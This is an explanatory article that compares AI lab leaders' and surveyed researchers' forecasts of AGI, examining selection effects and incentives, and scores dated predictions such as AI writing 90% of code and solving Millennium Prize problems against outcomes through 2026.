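They have also seen AI change their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. In Sacher and colleagues' polls, 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work.

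This is real evidence, but it comes from an unusual workplace. Anthropic has reorganised itself around AI, and much of its work is programming, which AI does especially well. Wilmers and colleagues also found a new bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An employee could reasonably conclude from this that AI will soon transform most office work, or that checking its output will slow everything down.

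Private information could become more important. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to use models that could do AI research only internally, and four expected a public release. If the ten are right, outsiders may no longer catch up within a few months.

### Believers join AI companies

Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to join a company whose purpose is to build it. So the staff of such a company would expect AGI earlier than average even if they learned nothing new after joining.

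The effect can be large. Suppose researchers' dates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The earliest tenth are those whose dates are more than 1.28 standard deviations before the mean. Their average date is

μ − σ × φ(1.28)/0.10 ≈ μ − 1.75σ

where φ(1.28) ≈ 0.175 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. If the mean is 2050 and the standard deviation is 12 years, the earliest tenth give an average date of 2029. Both of those inputs are invented, but they show that choosing people by their beliefs could turn a typical researcher's date into a typical lab leader's.

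Companies also hire for skill, and people also join for the pay or to work with friends, so timelines only partly determine who works there. Suppose that companies hire the top tenth on an overall measure of suitability and interest, and that this measure has a correlation of 0.5 with predicting early dates. The average shift is then half as large, about 0.88 standard deviations, and the staff's average predicted date is between 2039 and 2040.

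A bell curve is also a poor fit for AI timelines, because no forecast can be earlier than today but some are centuries away. Fitting the curve to the logarithm of the waiting time avoids this problem. If the typical wait is 24 years and one standard deviation doubles or halves it, the earliest tenth of forecasts have a typical wait of 24 × 2^(−1.75), or about seven years.

If Anthropic's polls are accurate, 39% of US adults, or around 100 million people, expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A company could easily fill every post with people who already held that view, so selection could explain the entire gap in the polls, though this doesn't prove that it did.

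Older data provide better evidence. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared dated public statements about human-level AI and found that, as of 2015, researchers who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The difference was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic. OpenAI was founded at the end of that year, so neither its unreleased models nor the fortunes people have since made in AI can explain this gap.

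However, people who work on AGI might understand it better, and the data include only people who chose to make a public prediction. Muehlhauser noted that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Researchers disagreed this much long before AI companies existed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. An employer that recruited only from the first group would have had a staff more optimistic than the field as a whole.

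Several people told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading labs. Working together may then strengthen their beliefs, because colleagues tend to hear the same arguments. One participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies were mainly interested in applications and making money, and that people there tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that building advanced AI doesn't automatically make people expect AGI soon.

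A group selected for its belief in AI can still be right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes several people who decided early that AI would be enormously important and devoted their careers to it, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought at the time that this was a bad bet and now admits that it succeeded. But people write essays like this about bets that succeeded, and those who bet on AI in the 1960s waited much longer. Selection mainly means that a hundred believers at one company don't count as a hundred independent opinions, because the company would have attracted believers whether or not they were right.

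### What leaders gain from optimism

An AI company needs investors, customers and talented staff, who are all easier to attract if AGI seems close. Sceptics in the interviews made this point, saying that labs have to satisfy investors while academics have to satisfy reviewers.

Sounding more confident in public than in careful writing would be one sign of salesmanship in a leader. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In his written statement the following month, he used "possibly" for those years and "almost certainly" only for 2030. The difference is noticeable, but most people speak less carefully than they write.

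Private messages are a better test of whether leaders believe their public statements, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed many. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders told Musk that neural networks had been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. Greg Brockman made much the same argument to Congress a year later. These e-mails suggest that OpenAI's leaders believed what they said in public.

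However, the e-mails give few dates for AGI, so we can't tell from them whether anyone privately expected it later than they claimed. Musk was also OpenAI's most important donor at the time, and its leaders wanted more money for computing, so they had much the same reason to sound optimistic to him as they later had with investors. The lawsuit produced private notes from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, but the notes don't show that money influenced his forecasts.

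Securities filings encourage caution while interviews encourage optimism, so neither necessarily gives a leader's honest median forecast. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet warned investors that AI products could create new ethical, technological and legal problems, and it gave no date for AGI. Shane Legg, at Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, had for years given even odds of AGI by 2028. Alphabet's lawyers didn't necessarily disagree with him. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements, so its filings describe what could go wrong and avoid bold predictions.

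People with less to gain have also given early dates, so a financial motive is evidently not necessary for optimism about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before publishing *AI 2027*, and his median was 2028. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had no AI company to promote, guessed that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

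Even when a leader does have a strong motive, the forecast may be right. A motive makes a statement weaker evidence, because the leader might have made it anyway. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. A leader then predicts that it will. If leaders would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the new odds are

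(1/4) × (0.9/0.6) = 0.375

which is a chance of about 27%. If leaders would say it 90% of the time in either case, the prediction is worthless as evidence and the chance stays at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if leaders were *more* likely to predict AGI by 2030 when it wasn't coming. The incentive to attract investors is a good reason to ignore a leader's prediction, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite.

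### Are surveyed researchers too slow to react?

The gap could also come from researchers predicting dates that are too late. Most researchers specialise in a small part of AI, so they may not notice that the field is speeding up until a product like ChatGPT makes it obvious. The sudden jump in the surveys' HLMI date fits this explanation well.

Some of the gap comes from old data, since people often compare leaders' predictions from 2026 with researchers' predictions from 2023. Only newer results from the same survey could show how much of the gap remains.

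But narrow specialisation can't explain LEAP's late dates. Its experts, who answered in 2026, are not all AI researchers. Its superforecasters are generalists, and their median was only three years earlier than the experts'.

Academic culture may explain more of the gap than specialisation does. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a realistic medium-term possibility, partly because the field's first predictions had failed badly. When AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger ones not to claim too much.

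The interviews suggest that this caution has lasted. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise an idea may seem not to know enough about it. A PhD student said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot, and a company researcher said that academics worried about losing funding. So academics also have incentives, which favour predicting later dates.

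Researchers may also overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of machines doing *every* task by 2047. Sam Altman's goal is a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a target, not a forecast, and he may mean something narrower than the whole job, but the gap is still very large for a single occupation.

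This disagreement probably matters more than the others, because when AI research is automated affects every later date. If AI can do AI research by about 2028, it could speed up progress on everything else, and it is reasonable to forecast AGI soon afterwards. If AI research is one of the last jobs to be automated, people will have to solve most of the remaining problems, and dates in the 2040s or 2050s make more sense.

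In the interviews, 15 of the 25 participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. AI can already produce plenty of ideas, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few that will matter. A model trained on ordinary research may also learn to select ordinary ideas.

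## How have lab leaders' dated predictions turned out?

Most of the dates lab leaders now give for AGI fall between 2027 and 2035, so nobody can score them yet. But the same people have predicted what AI would do within a few months or years, and several of those predictions are now due. Few came with resolution criteria, so scoring them requires choosing a fair test, and that choice often determines whether a prediction counts as correct.

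### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later he said Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

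Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim that month. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about half of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90%.

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code missed its deadline if it refers only to code that companies keep, which is how most people would understand it. His best defence is that programmers also write scripts that they run once and throw away. Counting those would have brought AI's share much closer to 90%.

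The prediction later came true at Anthropic. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%, according to 金融界's Chinese financial news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish the figure somewhere more official than an interview, and a company has good legal reasons to be careful about numbers in a securities filing.

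The filing also shows why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer wrote everything by hand in 2024 and still writes as much by hand today, AI would account for 44/45 of the code, or 98%, without having replaced any of that engineer's typing. Redwood made a similar point in 2025, when it guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

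### How late was it?

The delay ratio compares the two waits:

delay ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

Anthropic passed 90% somewhere between about seven and 18 months after Amodei spoke in March 2025. Redwood put the share at only half at the start of that period, and the filing's figure is for September 2026, at the end of it.

| Predicted wait | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
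|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 | 6 |
| 4.5 months (the midpoint) | 1.6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 3 |

The true ratio is probably between the extremes. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that some leading engineers no longer wrote any code, though they were presumably ahead of their colleagues. Redwood had expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months, which would give a ratio of 2 to 3.3 against the midpoint.

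All these figures are for one company, but Amodei said "the code", not "our code". The Information reported the prediction as 90% of all code, and Redwood called its own narrower reading charitable. The industry as a whole was far behind. According to AI Productivity, AI wrote about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and about 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025. Both shares are probably much higher now, but there seems to be no reliable 2026 figure for the whole industry. If the industry's share is still below 90% in December 2026, 21 months after the prediction, the ratio of actual to predicted time will be at least 3.5 for the six-month deadline and 7 for the three-month one.

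Anthropic had advantages over a typical employer. Its engineers use new models before anyone else, have a commercial reason to test their own product heavily, and work on a codebase that is only a few years old. A bank with forty-year-old software and strict security rules will take longer even with the same model. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, expected most of the industry to report similar figures "in the coming months" but thought some companies would take longer.

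Redwood also scored Amodei as a forecaster. It read "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Redwood's author, who had doubted the prediction, claimed to have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. By that measure the author clearly did better, though not by a humiliating margin.

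### Altman on agents and new insights

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

The best evidence against his prediction comes from his own company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and that the agents' total running time didn't overtake the researchers' working time until June. If agents hadn't transformed the work of the people building them by the end of 2025, they are unlikely to have materially changed many other companies. The programmer Willison (2026) described 2026 as the year when programming with agents "really took off", at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

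But Altman had written only that people "may" see the "first" agents, and businesses did start paying for them in 2025. Anthropic announced that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by that November. The agents arrived on time, but the material change in output came later. If that change is dated to June 2026, it took 17 months instead of 12, a delay ratio of about 1.4.

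Altman's next prediction was more accurate. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out novel insights. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. According to Todd, it also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions, though formal validation could take several years. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

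People chose these problems. Real insight arguably includes seeing which question to ask, and it is reasonable to want that from AI, but Altman did not predict it. It is easier to argue that he predicted too little, because AI may already have produced a novel insight before he wrote his essay. In May 2025, a month earlier, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.

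### From "PhD-level" to "smarter than any human"

In June 2024 Mira Murati predicted that AI would reach PhD-level intelligence on specific tasks in about a year and a half. By one measure, it took about three months. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts with doctorates in those subjects scored about 70%. The delay ratio is therefore 3/18, or 0.17. This is the only prediction discussed here that clearly came true much earlier than its author expected.

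Murati's prediction was also one of the easiest to get right, because she didn't list any tasks and success on a single one would be enough. The phrase "for specific tasks" seems to rule out reading "PhD-level" as the ability to do a PhD. On that reading the prediction would be wrong, since people earn doctorates by working on an original problem for years, and no AI system was doing that by December 2025.

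In August 2023, Amodei thought that within two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The nearest test is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI model and then guessed which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. An hour allows many more chances to catch a model contradicting itself. But Amodei was probably right, because seeming well educated is easier than passing for human.

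Elon Musk made a much bolder prediction in March 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, which was exactly the mark needed for a gold medal. A few of the teenagers got full marks, so some people were still better than AI even in one of its strongest subjects.

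In 2023, GPT-4 already had more factual knowledge than any person, so if Musk meant that the models of 2025 would surpass everyone in breadth of knowledge, he was predicting something that had already happened. His 2020 prediction that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025 also failed, by a wider margin. His current prediction, that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, has less than a month left. AI has now solved mathematical problems that no person who tried them had solved, but in Hong's recent tests, none of six leading models did ordinary office tasks as well as Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

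### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced OpenAI's goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and called it "plausible", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

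Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded. Some of those measurements also provide little evidence about research. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a human researcher. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against treating this as three extra researchers, because an agent can run for a long time without discovering anything.

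OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more useful. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If they needed help with most tasks of that length, they must have needed it with nearly all tasks lasting several days.

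That doesn't prove OpenAI missed its goal, since its definition allows for human direction and real interns need plenty of help. METR's independent tests also support OpenAI, putting public models' 50% time horizons at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The goal was probably met in the sense OpenAI described, though people who expected an intern that could work unsupervised for days would disagree.

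OpenAI's next goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder. The company says people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Will Anthropic get "powerful AI" by early 2027?

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, defining the term much as Amodei had in his essay about a "country of geniuses".

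Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, turned this into something people could check. Redwood reasoned that such a system could do three things with little or no human help:

- advance AI research at least as fast as people currently do
- do the remote part of scientific research at most organisations in most relevant fields
- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

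If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the prediction false. The author gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Redwood also sketched the milestones that would have to come first by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario to fit Anthropic's date.

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed-up for research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A day of human work | 1.8 times |
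| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | All or nearly all research engineering | Not needed |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Not needed |

Redwood suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to compare real models with the second column, since work inside an AI company is messier than METR's tests. Half of 27 hours is 13.5 hours, or a little under two working days. By this measure, the public models of November 2026 had passed the March signpost but were far from the June one, which is about 80 working hours. Reaching 80 hours would take about 2.6 more doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about nine months, so public models would reach the June 2026 signpost in about August 2027.

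Other evidence supports this. One of the June signposts was that AI would usually succeed at writing efficient software to run a large model on an unfamiliar type of chip. Udinmwen reported that in November OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks of this general kind, known as inference work.

AI improved faster than Redwood's sceptical forecast predicted, but more slowly than Anthropic's date required. Redwood's forecast extended METR's earlier trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and public models reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

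Amodei's prediction will probably fail, though there is still a case for waiting before calling it a miss. The companies' best models are not public and may be months ahead of the released ones. AI already meets one part of his definition, proving unsolved theorems, more impressively than he could have expected. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, but a company that had nearly automated its research should be seeing a much bigger change than that. Amodei himself seems to have backed away from the prediction in February 2026, when he gave even odds of powerful AI within one to three years.

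### One hit in five, or only slightly too optimistic?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little". Someone who assumed that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions. In its issue of 4 September 2026, only one of five settled forecasts had come true.

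Only three of those five predictions came from company leaders: Amodei on code, Altman on agents and Musk on AI smarter than any human. The Ledger marked all three as missed. The one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other missed prediction was a 2016 claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

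The leaders scored zero out of three on the Ledger, worse than the headline figure. But three predictions is a tiny sample, and the Ledger says it looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. It also published this issue two days before OpenAI announced its research intern and about two months before Anthropic's amended filing. Adding the other predictions that are now due, or allowing for delay, changes the result a good deal.

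| Prediction | True by its deadline? | True within three times the predicted wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans | No | Open until 2035 |
| Amodei, 2023: an hour's educated conversation | Probably | Probably |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human | No | Open until 2029 |
| Murati, 2024: PhD level on specific tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, 2025: agents change companies' output | No | Yes, for programming |
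| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | No | Yes, at Anthropic, counting from six months |
| Altman, 2025: new insights in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025: research intern | Yes, by its own definition | Yes |

Under strict deadlines, the leaders got four of these eight predictions right and four wrong. With Todd's allowance for delay, they got six right, and Musk's two are still open. The same people can therefore score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on which predictions one counts and how much delay one allows.

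The allowance triples the time a prediction has to come true, which adds many years to long-range predictions. A six-month forecast fails after 18 months, but a five-year forecast can't fail for 15 years. Todd's rule was about leaders' short-range expectations, and the record is too short to show whether it works for predictions made years in advance.

Predictions should be judged as strictly on what they claimed as on when it was due. The Ledger tested Hinton's claim by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That was a good test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but it didn't test his claim that AI would be better at the work.

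Todd isn't a neutral judge, as the October article discloses. In March 2025 Todd published a case for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of falling for company hype. A finding that company leaders were nearly right makes the March article look better. Todd also co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its similar verdict on company leaders is not independent support. However, the October article lists Todd's own errors, most of which were expecting too little, and the code and agent predictions fit the range of six to 18 months fairly well.

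The eight predictions in the table aren't a random sample either, because companies advertise the targets they reach and journalists remember bold claims that fail. Still, every prediction that clearly missed gave a date that was too early.

### Do leaders' AGI dates keep receding?

A common objection to lab leaders' forecasts is that AGI is always two or three years away. If so, the dates carry no information, because a leader would have given the same answer whatever had happened in the meantime. This is easy to test on anyone who has given several dates for the same milestone:

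slippage = change in the predicted date ÷ time between the two predictions

A slippage of 0 means the predicted date stayed the same. A slippage of 1 means the milestone is still as far away as before, which is the claim in the objection.

Amodei's predictions are a good test because he has described much the same milestone since October 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic's date was around January 2027, about 22 months away. In February 2026 Amodei's even-odds date was one to three years away, with a midpoint of February 2028. The date had moved 13 months later in 11 months, a slippage of about 1.2 months per month. His more cautious date moved further. In February 2025 he thought powerful AI would "almost certainly" exist by 2030, but a year later he gave it about a 90% chance within ten years, or by early 2036.

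The first of these results is uncertain because Anthropic's 2025 statement didn't include a probability. Redwood noted that some of the company's wording suggested a chance above 50% and some suggested about 25%. If Anthropic meant 25%, Amodei's median may not have moved. The change from 2030 to 2036 is harder to attribute to ambiguous wording, since "almost certainly" can hardly mean much less than 90%.

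Legg's predicted date, by contrast, has not slipped in 14 years. In 2011 he gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and he was still giving them in December 2025. The wait he predicts has fallen from 17 years to no more than three, so the objection doesn't hold for him. He could still be wrong, because 2028 hasn't come yet and a person can also keep a date fixed by ignoring evidence.

Slippage isn't always a sign of bad faith or poor judgment. Take the invented forecaster from the start of this reference, whose median at the end of 2026 was mid-2033. Suppose that two years pass without AGI and that nothing else changes the forecaster's mind. The 19% chance given to 2027 and 2028 is gone, leaving 81%, and the new median is the point where half of that has been used up:

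19% + 81%/2 = 59.5%

The running total in the original table reaches 59.5% late in 2036. The median has moved more than three years in two years, a slippage of about 1.7, even though the forecaster has been consistent. This happens whenever someone gives AGI a high chance of arriving in the next few years but also thinks it could take decades.

This only partly excuses Amodei. AI improved quickly in 2025, which should have led him to move his dates earlier. He moved them later, and this suggests that he had expected even faster progress. Musk has less of an excuse, because his date for AI smarter than any human moved by one to two years in the 22 months after March 2024, and he had called the original date probable.

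### Was Brockman right in 2018?

Greg Brockman's claim that nobody could rule out near-term AGI doesn't belong in the table because it has no deadline. It was a claim about what people knew in 2018, so AGI arriving in 2028 wouldn't prove that he had good reasons for it. He may also have been right that nobody could be sure, even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2060.

One of his reasons, that the same basic method would keep working on new problems, has held up very well. In 2018 neural networks could play games, recognise images and translate text. Their successors now write most of the code at a leading AI company and prove theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than a century. People who were confident in 2018 that the approach was about to stall, as it had in the 1960s, were wrong.

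Brockman was wrong about computing power, one of the three steps in his argument. OpenAI's 2018 analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017 that took about 1.6 × 10²³ calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or roughly 130 times as many. If the computing power used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have grown about 100,000-fold over that period. AI still advanced a long way with much less computing power than the trend implied, which helps his case for his conclusion.

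None of this shows that neural networks can learn anything a person can, and Brockman did not claim that in 2018. We can say only that the possibility he refused to rule out looks much more likely now than it did then, and that it was reasonable to take it seriously at the time.

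## How have the survey forecasts turned out?

Survey forecasts are easier to score than the predictions lab leaders make in interviews, because the organisers write the questions in advance, everyone answers the same ones, and the dull forecasts are published alongside the bold ones. Dozens of forecasts about particular tasks and test scores had come due by December 2026. Most of the wrong forecasts about AI's abilities gave dates that were too late, by a few years for language and programming and by decades for mathematics. The main exceptions were games and robotics, where researchers expected progress too early.

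### The 2016 and 2022 milestones

In both the 2016 and 2022 waves of its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in his 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, the researchers' median date had been too early for six tasks and too late for six. They had expected AI to become good enough at poker by 2019 to win the World Series of Poker, and to be able to write a high-school history essay by 2023. Both happened on time. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

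The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had managed by 2023, all of them before the researchers' median date. For eight of them, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. AI had already done some of these tasks when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was 2027. AI Impacts had kept such tasks on the list so that the two surveys would match, and respondents may have assumed that they were misreading the question. That wouldn't explain the errors on five other tasks, which ChatGPT managed about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

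The forecast for simple Python code was one of the most clearly wrong, although graders disagree about the dates. Alexander thinks AI could write an algorithm like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, by 2021, so it could already do this when researchers in 2022 gave a median forecast of 2025. 80,000 Hours says the researchers expected simple Python code around 2027 and AI managed it by 2023 or 2024. By either account, the forecast was three or four years too late.

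In 2016, the same kind of researcher had answered the same questions with very good forecasts. Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem rather than really forecasting dates. The medians in Alexander's tables fit this suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly 2026, ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly 2027, five years away. Such round numbers are little help in predicting which task AI will manage first, and the order the 2022 group expected had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

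The typical date also moved three years later between the two waves, which were six years apart. That is a slippage of 0.5, or half a year for each year that passed. If Alexander is right, respondents said "about ten years" out of habit, and that answer happened to be about right in 2016.

### Did the "just right" verdict hold?

Alexander's even split between forecasts that were too early and too late also depended partly on when he graded them. A forecast of 2020 counted as too early once that year passed without the event, but a forecast of 2066 could count as too late only after AI had done the task. Since 2023, AI has done two of the three tasks that the 2016 researchers expected to happen last.

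| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
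| Write quicksort in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90.

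The verdict still fits the essay and poker forecasts, but it no longer fits the survey as a whole. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about 26 years too late on the Putnam and at least 40 years too late on theorems. Where they predicted a milestone too early, they were off by only a few years when Alexander graded them. Counting the misses in each direction hides this difference in size.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that AI had advanced more slowly in games and robotics than researchers expected in 2016, and faster in language and programming. The 2022 survey corrected some of these errors, moving the date for laundry more than five years later and the date for theorems 29 years earlier, though the new date for theorems was still 11 years too late.

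### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked about a harder task, solving an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI Impacts presents this wave of the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The surveyed researchers had predicted a wait of about 29 years, but it took 21 months, so the delay ratio is 1.75/29, or 0.06. Mira Murati's forecast of PhD-level AI, the most pessimistic of the lab leaders' predictions, had a ratio of 0.17.

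The prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. As Aaronson explained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force.

The proof builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Two others, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on the problem when OpenAI took it up, and Buckmaster's account of their role differs substantially from OpenAI's. Someone defending the 2054 date could therefore argue that AI didn't solve the problem by itself.

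That defence has become harder to sustain. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI results, which Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that mathematicians and AI had resolved. The survey's median would be decades out even without counting the first proof.

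LEAP used a looser test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem. The institute's longer report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median forecast of 60% by 2040.

A 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out 2026, so the forecast wasn't simply wrong. But suppose the experts thought the chance was the same in each of the fifteen years, given that it hadn't happened yet. Calling that yearly chance *h*,

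(1 − *h*)¹⁵ = 0.4, so *h* ≈ 0.06.

They would then have given it about a 6% chance of happening within a year, which it did. Todd, who was on the panel, gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off".

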